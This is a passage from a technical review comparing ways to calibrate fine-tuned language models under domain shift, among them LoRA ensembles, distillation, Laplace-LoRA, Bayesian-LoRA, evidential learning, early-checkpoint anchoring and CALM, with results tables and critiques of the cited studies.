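Temperature scaling reduced ECE most, followed by dropout sampling and then the ensemble, while the random classification layer increased it. The ensemble made fewer errors than a single model, but Xiao and colleagues suggest it helped calibration so little because all five copies start from the same pretrained checkpoint and so make similar predictions. The copies differ only in the starting weights of the new layers and in the randomness of training, whereas members of an image ensemble usually start from entirely different random weights.

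*LoRA Ensembles for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph, 2023) provides some evidence on this explanation. Its ensemble consists of five LoRA adapters for LLaMA-13b. The adapters share one 25-gigabyte copy of the model, and each adds only 30 megabytes. In each adapter's product $BA$, $A$ starts at random values and $B$ at zero, so every member initially makes the same predictions as the pretrained model.

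Adapters trained from a shared checkpoint can still differ enough to form a useful ensemble. On most of the six multiple-choice datasets that Wang and colleagues tested, the ensemble was more accurate and better calibrated than a single adapter. On one dataset, they varied only the starting values or only the order of the training questions. Each produced a benefit on its own, and varying the order helped more.

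But the benefit could disappear when training stopped early or when a strong penalty kept each member's predictions close to the pretrained model's. The default was 20 passes through the data, whereas Xiao and colleagues trained for at most five and stopped early. Their encoders may have stayed too similar for an ensemble to help, which would fit their explanation, but the two studies' models and tasks differ too much for a firm conclusion. A more direct test would measure how often the five copies disagree, or combine encoders with different pretraining, such as BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA.

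Temperature scaling might also win simply because it can lower confidence as much as needed to fit the held-out data, while an ensemble can lower it only as far as its members disagree. On science and technology questions from MMLU, with 411 training examples, the LoRA ensemble was right 41% of the time and still had an ECE of 40 points.

Wang and colleagues also tested the ensembles on new subjects, for example by training on commonsense questions and testing on MMLU. The ensembles improved ECE and log loss on these subjects but did not prevent the loss of accuracy from commonsense training. In some tests, low confidence was no better than chance at identifying questions from the new subject.

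Dropout sampling gave little benefit in these experiments, although it beat the ensemble in Xiao and colleagues' tests. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) found a similar contrast in *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*. On a test of whether sentences are grammatical, dropout sampling cut the smaller RoBERTa's in-domain ECE from 8.6 to 1.2, but for Llama 2 on school science questions it cut ECE only from 16.1 to 15.0. They suggest that dropout changes RoBERTa's output more than that of a language model with LoRA because RoBERTa's usual classification head has an extra hidden layer with dropout in front of it. Results from one kind of model are therefore a poor guide to which averaging method will suit another.

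### Distilling an ensemble into one model

A company may be willing to train several models but not to run them all on every text. Distillation trains a single student model to reproduce the probabilities of a larger teacher, here an ensemble. Guo, Pasunuru and Bansal (2021), in *An Overview of Uncertainty Calibration for Text Classification*, tried this with RoBERTa:

1. Fine-tune two copies of the encoder and correct each with a temperature that depends on the input.
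2. Average their probabilities to form the teacher.
3. Train a third copy on the correct labels and the teacher's probabilities together.

Models were trained on one dataset and tested on another of the same type, for example on two different paraphrase datasets. The table gives averages over these combinations.

| Method | ECE, in-domain | ECE, out-of-domain | Brier score, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
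| One ordinary model | 5.80 | 19.30 | 0.290 |
| Two-model ensemble | 6.10 | 16.61 | 0.276 |
| One model with temperature | 4.39 | 16.35 | 0.275 |
| Teacher (both methods) | 4.51 | 15.39 | 0.267 |
| Student | 5.66 | 17.17 | 0.281 |
| Student, teacher's temperature tuned again | 4.93 | 15.52 | 0.272 |

The better student nearly matches the teacher out-of-domain and takes no more compute to run than an ordinary model. Even an ensemble of two members from one checkpoint did about as well as temperature scaling, so this comparison is more favorable to ensembles than Xiao and colleagues' was. In-domain, the ensemble had a slightly higher ECE than one model but a better Brier score (0.118 against 0.122), as expected if averaging made some predictions underconfident but improved the probabilities overall.

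Most of the student's improvement seems to come from temperature scaling. When Guo, Pasunuru and Bansal distilled the ensemble without temperature scaling, the student's out-of-domain ECE was 19.89, no better than with ordinary training. Distilling one temperature-scaled model reduced it to 17.40, and adding a second to the teacher reduced it only to 17.17. The small gain from the second model makes sense if the student is trained on the teacher's probabilities only for source text. The two models presumably agree on most of that text, so few training examples reflect the disagreement that would matter on a new domain. Distilling on target text might work better, and it wouldn't require labels because the teacher supplies the probabilities.

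### Laplace-LoRA

Many different settings of an adapter's weights may fit a small training set almost equally well. A Bayesian method averages predictions over all these plausible settings instead of relying on the single one that training found. Computing the average exactly is infeasible, so Yang and colleagues approximate it after ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, in a method called Laplace-LoRA:

1. Fine-tune the adapter as usual, which gives weights $\hat\theta$.
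2. Measure how sharply the training loss curves upwards around $\hat\theta$ in each direction. If the loss is nearly flat in some direction, the data say little about the weights in that direction.
3. Treat the weights as normally distributed around $\hat\theta$, with wide variation in flat directions and little in steep ones.
4. For each new text, work out how much this variation would change the logits.
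5. Draw random logits from the resulting distribution, apply the softmax to each draw, and average the probabilities.

In step 3, the distribution is

$$\theta \sim \mathcal{N}(\hat\theta, \Sigma), \qquad \Sigma = (F + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

where $F$ is an estimate of the curvature and $\lambda$ limits the variation in flat directions. Developers can choose $\lambda$ from the training data alone, by a formula for how well the whole distribution explains those data, or tune it on held-out examples. If $J$ contains the gradients of the logits with respect to the weights, the logits in step 4 have covariance $J^\top \Sigma J$. This treats the logits as changing in a straight line when the weights change, which avoids running the network again for every draw.

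The adapter for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model has about 6 million weights, so a full curvature matrix would have about 36 trillion entries. Yang and colleagues handle each layer separately, build its part of the matrix from two smaller matrices, and store the larger one in compressed form.

A two-label classifier whose logits differ by 3 has a confidence of 95%. If this difference varies across plausible weights with a standard deviation of 0.5, averaging the predictions still gives a confidence of about 95%. If the standard deviation is 3, the averaged confidence falls to about 81%. Averaging should therefore lower confidence most on texts whose labels depend on weights that the training data did not determine. Unfamiliar texts may often be of this kind, but the method does not guarantee this.

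### From OpenBookQA to other questions

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on OpenBookQA, a set of four-choice science questions, and tested it on two similar datasets, ARC-Challenge and ARC-Easy, and on four subject areas from MMLU. They trained one version on all the data for 5,000 steps. They trained another on 80% of the data and used the remaining 20% to choose the most accurate checkpoint, fit a temperature and tune $\lambda$. The table gives ECE.

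| Test questions | Ordinary, 5,000 steps | Three-adapter ensemble | Laplace | Ordinary, best checkpoint | Temperature | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (source) | 16.1 | 13.3 | 6.4 | 9.8 | 7.2 | 3.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 22.2 | 18.5 | 8.8 | 12.2 | 9.4 | 5.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 15.8 | 13.4 | 6.2 | 8.6 | 6.3 | 3.1 |
| Computer science | 34.2 | 30.4 | 15.8 | 22.0 | 16.4 | 14.5 |
| Engineering | 38.4 | 31.7 | 25.5 | 20.7 | 16.1 | 12.8 |
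| Law | 35.2 | 32.7 | 24.7 | 28.4 | 22.7 | 23.9 |
| Health | 34.2 | 31.0 | 17.9 | 23.2 | 17.4 | 17.6 |

At 5,000 steps, Laplace-LoRA improved calibration far more than an ensemble of three adapters. The ensemble's accuracy was within about a point of a single adapter's on all six new sets of questions, which suggests that its members mostly get the same questions wrong. If every confidence bin was overconfident, mean confidence on computer science was 76% for one adapter, 72% for the ensemble and 61% for Laplace-LoRA.

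Much of this advantage disappears against a better baseline. At the best checkpoint, Laplace-LoRA still has a clearly lower ECE than temperature scaling on both ARC datasets, but the two are about equal on law and health. The temperature scaling results on MMLU vary by 5 to 6 points between runs, so the differences on computer science and engineering could be due to chance. Choosing the checkpoint matters about as much as the correction. On engineering, the uncorrected model at the best checkpoint has a lower ECE than Laplace-LoRA at 5,000 steps.

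These results don't show that Laplace-LoRA detects unfamiliar questions better than temperature scaling does. If every bin was again overconfident, the temperature-scaled model's mean confidence was 25 points lower on both computer science and law than on OpenBookQA, while Laplace-LoRA's was 23 points lower on computer science and 20 points lower on law.

On the law questions, Llama 2's probabilities have a worse log loss than uniform guessing, even after correction. Assigning 25% to each of the four answers would give a log loss of 1.39, while Llama 2 scores 1.81 at the best checkpoint, 1.65 with temperature scaling and 1.68 with Laplace-LoRA. It nevertheless answers 37% of the questions correctly. A lighter version of Laplace-LoRA, which varies only the adapter weights in the output layer, did better on law, with an ECE of 15.7 and a log loss of 1.49. This is surprising because the full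 version was usually better in the in-domain tests.

### Learning the variation during fine-tuning

Laplace-LoRA adds uncertainty around weights that ordinary training has already chosen. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) instead learns a distribution over the adapter's weights during fine-tuning. For each layer, two small random matrices, 9 × 9 in the main experiments, determine most of the variation in $A$ and $B$. Training fits the distributions of these matrices to the data but penalizes moving them far from a preset distribution, which helps keep them from becoming too narrow. At test time, the method draws four versions of the adapter and averages their predictions.

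Lin and colleagues repeated the OpenBookQA experiment with the same base model. The table compares their results with Laplace-LoRA at the best checkpoint.

| Test questions | Accuracy, Laplace (%) | Accuracy, Bayesian-LoRA (%) | ECE, Laplace | ECE, Bayesian-LoRA | Log loss, Laplace | Log loss, Bayesian-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (source) | 78.1 | 81.6 | 3.5 | 5.7 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
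| ARC-Challenge | 67.8 | 69.5 | 5.5 | 8.1 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| ARC-Easy | 76.7 | 78.9 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Computer science | 44.1 | 46.3 | 14.5 | 11.1 | 1.26 | 1.22 |
| Engineering | 45.8 | 37.5 | 12.8 | 20.4 | 1.27 | 1.26 |
| Law | 37.2 | 37.9 | 23.9 | 16.5 | 1.68 | 1.42 |
| Health | 46.6 | 50.6 | 17.6 | 12.9 | 1.35 | 1.20 |

Laplace-LoRA has the lower ECE on OpenBookQA and ARC, and Bayesian-LoRA has the lower ECE on three of the four MMLU areas. Lin and colleagues attribute Bayesian-LoRA's advantage on MMLU to learning the uncertainty during training, since a correction fitted afterwards can become outdated when the data change substantially. In engineering, the exception, Bayesian-LoRA is 8 points less accurate and much worse calibrated, yet its log loss is slightly lower, which is puzzling. On law, its log loss is still above 1.39.

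The Bayesian-LoRA paper overstates the gain over ordinary fine-tuning. Its figures for ordinary LoRA match those of Yang and colleagues, but they come from two versions of the model. The ECE of 9.8 on OpenBookQA is from the best checkpoint, while the 34.2 on computer science is from the model trained for 5,000 steps. At the best checkpoint, ordinary LoRA's ECE on computer science is 22.0, so Bayesian-LoRA halves it rather than cutting it by two thirds.

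Lin and colleagues also trained Bayesian-LoRA with label smoothing of 0.1, which could have lowered confidence by itself. One of their checks suggests that smoothing isn't the main cause. When they reduced the random variation almost to zero, ECE on OpenBookQA rose from 5.7 to 9.8, the same as for ordinary LoRA. This is good evidence if the reduced version also used smoothing, but they did not repeat the check on the new subjects.

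Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, reduce the number of random quantities much further. An adapter of rank $r$ is a sum of $r$ simple parts, each the product of one column of $B$ and one row of $A$. Their method puts a random switch $z_j$, either 0 or 1, on each part:

$$\Delta W = \sum_{j=1}^{r} z_j\, b_j a_j$$

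Training fits both the adapter's rank-one components and the probability that each one is switched on. A rank-8 adapter therefore needs only eight extra parameters for each weight matrix. At test time, the method samples ten on/off settings for the components and averages the resulting predictions. This resembles dropout sampling, except that dropout uses the same fixed probability for every component.

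Zhang and colleagues report that the method calibrates language models well without reducing accuracy on reasoning benchmarks. Its benefit under domain shift depends on whether adapters with different parts switched on give different answers to unfamiliar texts. These adapters may give more similar answers than separately trained ones because they all use the same $r$ parts.

### Correcting confidence and disagreement separately

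An ensemble can also be badly calibrated, and a single temperature corrects this only crudely. JUCAL, by Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, instead adjusts the members' average prediction and their disagreement separately.

Suppose the three members of a two-label ensemble each compute the difference between their two logits. On a familiar text, all three get 2, and the ensemble's confidence is 88%. On an unfamiliar text, they get 4, 2 and 0. The average difference is still 2, but the ensemble's confidence is 79%. Doubling each member's distance from the average changes the differences on the unfamiliar text to 6, 2 and −2, which lowers confidence to 67%. Confidence on the familiar text stays at 88% because the members agree.

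A correction like this could address ensemble members' tendency to disagree too little about unfamiliar text, which averaging does not fix. But developers have to fit the size of the adjustment on labelled examples. If those come only from the source domain, members may disagree about them too rarely to show how much weight disagreement should get in other domains. The right adjustment may also differ between domains, just as the best temperature for RoBERTa differed between Quora and Twitter.

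### Benefit against cost

Lin and colleagues measured the cost of several methods on a commonsense dataset, relative to training and running one ordinary LoRA model.

| Method | Training time | Inference time |
|---|---|---|
| Three checkpoints from one run | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Three separately trained models | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Laplace-LoRA, output layer only | 1.05 | 1.9 |
| Laplace-LoRA, all adapter weights | 1.12 | 4.4 |
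| Bayesian-LoRA, two draws | 1.23 | 1.5 |
| Bayesian-LoRA, four draws | 1.23 | 2.8 |

Laplace-LoRA takes little compute to fit but a lot to use, because it needs the gradients of the logits for every new text. Yang and colleagues emphasise the training side, estimating that it could add as little as 1% to fine-tuning time, but inference compute matters far more for a classifier that processes millions of messages. Distillation with a two-model teacher requires training three models, but the student runs as fast as an ordinary classifier.

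Averaging the last three checkpoints of a single run does not add training time. For Yang and colleagues' best OpenBookQA checkpoint, this gave an ECE of 7.1 on ARC-Challenge and 17.4 on computer science, roughly as good as temperature scaling. But it is not a safe default, because on the grammar test it raised the smaller RoBERTa's in-domain ECE from 8.6 to 13.6.

To justify the extra computation, any of these methods should beat a well-chosen checkpoint with a fitted temperature. Laplace-LoRA does so on questions similar to its training data, and Bayesian-LoRA appears to do so on most of the less similar ones. Ensembles can also reduce errors, as Xiao and colleagues found, which temperature scaling cannot do.

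Running the extra models only on texts where the first one has low confidence would save money, but it would miss the confident mistakes that disagreement between models is supposed to reveal.

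## Larger language models fine-tuned to choose among answers

The Llama models in the previous section generate text one token at a time and have no classification layer. A developer can still use such a model as a classifier by listing the possible answers in the prompt, each labeled with a letter, and comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the letters.

### Reading confidence from the option letters

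The procedure takes one run of the model per question:

1. Write the question, the options labelled A to D, and the word "Answer:".
2. Take the logits that the model gives the tokens A, B, C and D as the next token.
3. Apply the softmax to those four logits alone.

If the logits are 12, 9, 8 and 8, the probabilities are 0.92, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.02, and the confidence is 0.92. The model may have assigned half of its next-token probability to words such as "The" or "Sure", but step 3 discards that half and rescales the rest. For fine-tuning, developers use the same format and apply the log loss to the correct letter.

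An encoder fine-tuned on SWAG scores each ending separately, whereas a generative model reads all the options together, so their order can affect its answer. Akturk, Sahin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Advancing the Calibration-Compute Frontier of LLM Classifiers via Asymmetric Duos* that how the tokeniser splits the text around the answer letter can also matter.

A model can also state its confidence in generated text, for example as "80%" or "high", and the percentages it gives for different answers need not add up to 100%. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, asked six models for a percentage for each of the four options in turn, using questions from MMLU. The instruction-tuned Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters had an ECE of 71 points. Only one option in four is right, so if the model was overconfident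 throughout, its average confidence per option was about 96%. Stated percentages were 18 points higher on average when the prompt presented an answer as the model's own than when it presented the same answer as the user's.

All the figures below come from option letters unless stated otherwise.

### Base and instruction-tuned models

Before training on the task, a developer has to choose between a base model, which has only been pretrained, and an instruction-tuned version. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the two on MMLU, running the instruction-tuned versions both with and without the chat template, the markup that separates the user's messages from the model's.

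| Model | ECE, base | ECE, instruction-tuned | ECE, instruction-tuned with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average and ECE by 13.1. The template added another 2.7 points of ECE.

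Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe this ECE as covering all four options, but the results fit a calculation on the top answer alone. With the template, Gemma 3 4B is wrong on 42% of the questions and has a Brier score of 0.416. A model with that error rate that was certain of every answer would have a Brier score of 0.42 on its top answers, but only 0.21 averaged over all four options.

*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared eight pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. Instruction tuning worsened calibration in five pairs and improved it in three. For Qwen2.5-7B, it lowered ECE from 17.3 to 6.6.

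Neither study trained the models on the task. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) did, and tested them on new datasets, but it started only from instruction-tuned models. It links poor calibration after fine-tuning to the model's prior knowledge. The missing experiment would measure one model's ECE on the same new domain before any tuning, after instruction tuning, and after fine-tuning on the task.

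### Near-certainty after task training

Xie and colleagues ran the most detailed recent test of task training under shift. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B on the 2,251 training questions of ARC-Easy, using rank-8 LoRA, and tested it on three other datasets. ARC-Challenge comes from the same school science exams as ARC-Easy but contains the questions that simple retrieval and word-matching programs got wrong. SciQ is also about science. CommonsenseQA asks about everyday situations and has five options per question instead of four.

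The last column below is accuracy plus ECE, which equals mean confidence if every bin is overconfident.

| Test questions | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Implied mean confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (source) | 92.8 | 6.54 | 99.4 |
| SciQ | 92.4 | 6.72 | 99.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 79.8 | 18.25 | 98.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.1 | 25.42 | 97.5 |

The assumption is plausible here, because switching to equal-count bins changes none of these ECEs by more than 0.3 points. Accuracy fell by up to 21 points between datasets, but confidence fell by less than 2. Giving every answer a confidence of 92.8%, the model's accuracy on ARC-Easy, would have produced a lower ECE on all three new datasets.

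Little of the calibration error on the two science datasets comes from the shift. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on ARC-Challenge itself, its ECE there was only a point lower, at 17.24. When they fine-tuned it on SciQ, its ECE on SciQ was 0.3 points lower, at 6.42. The shift probably matters more on CommonsenseQA. Akturk and colleagues fine-tuned the closely related Llama-3.1-8B on that dataset and got an ECE of 17.5 at 82.3% accuracy.

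Akturk and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on CommonsenseQA and measured its confidence separately for right and wrong answers. Confidence averaged 99.7% when the model was right and 98.5% when it was wrong, so confidence this high is of little use for catching errors. The median gap between the correct letter's logit and the highest logit among the other letters was 22, which means odds of more than a billion to one in favor of the correct letter.

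### Anchoring to an early checkpoint

Xie and colleagues found that ECE was lowest near the start of fine-tuning. On SciQ, further training raised Llama3-8B's accuracy from 93.0% to 93.4% but its ECE from 2.8 to 6.3. Stopping early would avoid most of this, but they wanted to keep the extra accuracy too. Their method therefore saves an early version of the model and uses it to restrain the rest of training:

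1. Save the pretrained model, or a checkpoint from 5 to 15 steps into fine-tuning, as the anchor.
2. Record the anchor's probabilities $p^{\text{early}}$ for every training question.
3. Average the anchor's internal vectors over all questions with the same correct letter, giving more weight to questions on which the anchor favoured that letter. This produces one prototype vector per letter.
4. Turn each question's similarity to the prototypes into a second set of probabilities, $q$.
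5. Fine-tune on the log loss plus a penalty for moving away from $p^{\text{early}}$ and $q$.

The loss is

$$L = L_{\text{log}} + \alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}(p^{\text{early}} \,\|\, p) + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$$

where $p$ is the current prediction, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are between 0.1 and 0.3. For a single question with correct answer $y$, written as a vector with a 1 for the correct letter, the loss is lowest at

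$$p = \frac{y + \alpha\, p^{\text{early}} + \beta\, q}{1 + \alpha + \beta}$$

The method therefore amounts to label smoothing with a strength that varies by question, whereas ordinary smoothing uses the same strength for every question. With $\alpha = \beta = 0.2$, the target for the correct letter is 98% if $p^{\text{early}}$ gives it 0.95 and $q$ gives it 0.9. If both give it 0.4, the target is 83%.

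Both penalties improve calibration. When the model was trained and tested on ARC-Challenge, ECE fell from 17.2 to 7.5 with the first penalty alone, 7.8 with the second alone, and 3.6 with both. Using a late checkpoint as the anchor gave an ECE of 9.7, and on ARC-Easy a late anchor did not help. The best anchor on both ARC datasets was the pretrained model itself, which fits He and colleagues' argument about forgetting but doesn't prove it.

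### Evidential fine-tuning

The closest rival in these tests is evidential learning, which replaces the softmax. Li, Rügamer and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLMs with Information-Theoretic Evidential Deep Learning*, explain the original version and then modify it. The model's output for each option becomes a non-negative amount of evidence $e_k$, and the probability of option $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e_k + 1}{\sum_j (e_j + 1)}$$

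With no evidence for any of four options, each gets a probability of 25%. Evidence of 12 for one option and none for the others gives that option 13/16, or 81%. To reach 99%, it needs evidence of 296. Large outputs turn into evidence almost one for one, so the raw output must also be close to 296. High confidence is much easier to reach with a softmax, which is exponential, so a logit 5.7 above the other three is enough for 99%.

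The total evidence provides information that the probabilities don't. Evidence of 0 for each of four options and evidence of 9 for each both give every option a probability of 25%, but the model has no evidence in the first case and conflicting evidence in the second.

Evidential training can still produce overconfidence, because its loss keeps falling as evidence for the correct option grows, and the usual penalty applies only to evidence for wrong options. Li and colleagues' version, IB-EDL, adds random noise to the outputs before they become evidence and penalises large outputs for every option. The model learns how much noise to add, so any output that is both large and precise is penalised. IB-EDL adds less than 2% to the computation.

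### How the methods compare on new questions

The table gives Xie and colleagues' results for Llama3-8B after training on ARC-Easy. The last row is the constant baseline, calculated with the ordinary model's accuracy.

| Method | ECE, ARC-Challenge | Accuracy (%) | ECE, SciQ | Accuracy (%) | ECE, CommonsenseQA | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.25 | 79.8 | 6.72 | 92.4 | 25.42 | 72.1 |
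| Label smoothing | 18.69 | 76.2 | 4.98 | 90.9 | 21.82 | 72.2 |
| Focal loss | 16.26 | 77.0 | 5.47 | 91.0 | 19.49 | 72.9 |
| Mixup | 17.85 | 78.5 | 6.14 | 91.9 | 23.78 | 71.1 |
| Distilled ensemble | 16.55 | 77.9 | 5.17 | 92.0 | 21.84 | 72.7 |
| Evidential | 13.27 | 79.7 | 2.32 | 92.7 | 18.40 | 72.5 |
| IB-EDL | 11.14 | 79.8 | 3.17 | 92.4 | 16.05 | 72.2 |
| Early anchor | 9.25 | 77.6 | 2.50 | 92.2 | 12.48 | 73.1 |
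| Constant 92.8% | 13.0 | 79.8 | 0.4 | 92.4 | 20.7 | 72.1 |

Label smoothing seems to improve calibration on CommonsenseQA but not on ARC-Challenge. On both, it lowered implied mean confidence by about 3 points, to 94% or 95%, close to the target set by a smoothing strength of 0.05. But on ARC-Challenge, the smoothed model also lost 3.6 points of accuracy, which cancelled the benefit.

Anchoring gives the lowest ECE on ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA. On SciQ, the evidential models' low ECE depends on how the bins are chosen, as does label smoothing's. With equal-count bins, ECE on SciQ is 5.5 for the original evidential model and 5.8 for IB-EDL, compared with 3.1 for anchoring.

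Anchoring's improvement comes partly from lowering confidence overall. On ARC-Easy its mean confidence was between 91% and 94%, compared with 99% for the ordinary model. But its confidence also fell more on harder questions, dropping 4 to 8 points from ARC-Easy to ARC-Challenge, compared with 1.3 for the ordinary model. Accuracy fell by 15 points over the same shift, so an ECE of 9.25 remained. About 2 points of that ECE arose because anchoring reduced accuracy on ARC-Challenge. IB-EDL kept its accuracy there and had an ECE only 1.9 points higher, so it may be the better choice when every error has serious consequences.

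The comparison lacks a temperature-scaled baseline. Xie and colleagues note that such corrections do poorly under shift, but that is a reason to include the baseline. In Akturk and colleagues' in-domain tests of Qwen2-7B, scaling with a single temperature gave a lower ECE than IB-EDL on five of six datasets. IB-EDL may also lower confidence too far. On OpenBookQA, its ECE was 9.4 at an accuracy of 90.8%. Overconfidence alone can't explain that ECE, because mean confidence would have to exceed 100%.

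Akturk and colleagues' method multiplies the logits of a larger fine-tuned model and a smaller one by separate factors, fitted on held-out questions, and adds the results. It calibrated slightly better than temperature scaling on most datasets, cutting ECE on ARC-Challenge from 4.4 to 3.9. It also increased computation by about 22%. They did not test it on new domains.

Xie and colleagues tested anchoring under shift with only one language model and one source dataset, and their target questions are fairly close to that source. Calibration can be much worse on more distant subjects. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a Bayesian version of LoRA trained on OpenBookQA had an ECE of 7 on ARC-Challenge but 26 on chemistry questions and 30 on physics.

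### Bilevel training of preference-tuned models

*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* starts from models already trained on human preferences, which tends to make them overconfident. Its method, CALM, builds a more flexible form of temperature scaling into further fine-tuning. Each token $k$ in the vocabulary gets its own multiplier $d_k$ and constant $l_k$, which change its logit from $z_k$ to $d_k z_k + l_k$.

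The method is called bilevel because one optimisation problem sits inside another. The inner problem is to find model weights that give a low log loss on the training data. The outer problem is to choose the multipliers and constants that make predictions on held-out inputs as spread out as possible, while the weights still solve the inner problem. The outer problem needs no labels. Solving the inner problem completely after every change would take far too long, so CALM approximates it:

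1. Copy the model and take 20 training steps with the copy, to estimate how low the log loss could go.
2. Measure how far the current model's loss is above that estimate.
3. Update the weights, multipliers and constants in a direction that spreads out the predictions, adding a correction towards lower loss whenever that direction would not reduce the gap quickly enough.

The outer objective only pushes confidence down, without comparing it with accuracy, so the requirement to keep the log loss low has to stop the decrease at a suitable point.

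For the main test, the researchers trained on Alpaca, a set of general instructions and responses, and tested on multiple-choice questions from four exam-style datasets. The test data differ from the training data in answer format as well as subject. The table compares CALM with a temperature fitted on Alpaca and one fitted on 1,000 labelled multiple-choice questions.

| Model | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, Alpaca temperature | ECE, CALM | ECE, CALM, mean of 3 runs | ECE, temperature from target questions | Accuracy before and after CALM (%) |
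|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 17.8 | 25.1 | 10.5 | 11.0 ± 8.5 | 2.2 | 66.8 → 64.5 |
| Vicuna-7B | 5.8 | 9.5 | 3.8 | 4.0 ± 0.2 | 2.9 | 44.7 → 45.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 11.2 | 6.1 | 8.8 | 8.9 ± 0.2 | 5.9 | 59.7 → 59.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 33.5 | 27.4 | 8.2 | 14.9 ± 12.1 | 5.6 | 59.8 → 51.6 |

CALM beats the Alpaca temperature on three of the four models. For Llama, that temperature was 0.53, which raised the confidence of an already overconfident model, while the multiple-choice questions required 2.18. But CALM's results for Llama and Mistral vary so much between runs that a single training run could easily bring little improvement. Mistral also lost 8 points of accuracy.

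The choice of settings also favours CALM. The researchers tried 12 combinations of learning rates for each model and kept the one with the lowest ECE. The ECEs they list for the selected settings are identical to the reported test results, so they may have chosen the settings using the test questions. A developer who has labelled target questions could use them to fit a temperature instead, which gave a lower ECE on all four models and left accuracy unchanged.

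The separate adjustment for each token seems to matter, since Mistral's ECE was 31.4 when all tokens shared one multiplier and one constant. Separate values can correct a preference for a particular letter, which a single temperature can't do. They can also change which answer the model chooses. Accuracy with the shared values was 59.9%.

A temperature can transfer better when the answer format stays the same. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) calibrated a version of Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B on three sets of multiple-choice questions and tested it on ARC-Challenge. Temperature scaling reduced ECE on the test set from 12.1 to 6.8. The study's own method, which adds a loss term that pulls confidence towards the accuracy of its confidence bin, reduced it to 6.9.

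For that method, the original study reports an in-domain ECE of 2.4 with the Llama model, while *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* reports 24.1 on a similar mixture of questions. The gap may come from different training settings, but it is a good reason not to trust a ranking in which researchers tuned their competitors' methods themselves.

### Comparison with the earlier encoders

When the dataset changed, Llama3-8B's confidence fell far less relative to its accuracy than RoBERTa's did. RoBERTa's implied confidence fell nearly as much as its accuracy from SNLI to MNLI, and about three quarters as much from SWAG to HellaSWAG. Llama3-8B's confidence fell less than a tenth as much as its accuracy from ARC-Easy to CommonsenseQA. Its in-domain ECE was also higher, at 6.5 compared with about 2 for RoBERTa.

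Llama3-8B's worse calibration could be due to its smaller training set or its different task rather than its size. It has about 70 times as many parameters as RoBERTa, but RoBERTa was trained on SNLI, which has about 240 times as many training examples as ARC-Easy. When Kim and colleagues trained RoBERTa on a few hundred texts, it had an ECE of 4 to 11 points. The tasks also differ, because ARC-Easy's science questions test knowledge that the model mostly acquired in pretraining, while an SNLI pair contains nearly everything needed to label it.

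Akturk and colleagues' in-domain results for two Llama models come closer to isolating the effect of model size, because both models had the same training data and answer format.

| Dataset | Accuracy, 1B (%) | ECE, 1B | Accuracy, 8B (%) | ECE, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 52.4 | 46.4 | 80.3 | 19.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 69.8 | 28.7 | 82.3 | 17.5 |
| RACE | 75.8 | 14.0 | 89.7 | 7.4 |

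The larger model has a much lower ECE on every dataset, but only because it makes fewer errors. Its implied mean confidence is higher than the smaller model's. On ARC-Challenge, both models are about 99% confident, although the smaller one is wrong on nearly half of the questions.

RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions from English exams, has far more training examples than the other two. The smaller model's implied confidence on RACE is only 90%, which suggests that training set size matters substantially. But RACE also includes a passage to read, so the lower confidence could come from the task instead.

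The models also differ in how their confidence is read. RoBERTa's probabilities come from a classification layer that starts with random weights, while Llama's come from the output layer it used in pretraining, restricted to the letters of the answer options. To separate these influences, researchers could train Llama3-8B on SNLI samples of increasing size and test it on MNLI, once with option letters and once with a new classification layer. Training RoBERTa on the same samples would show how much of the difference in calibration is due to the model.
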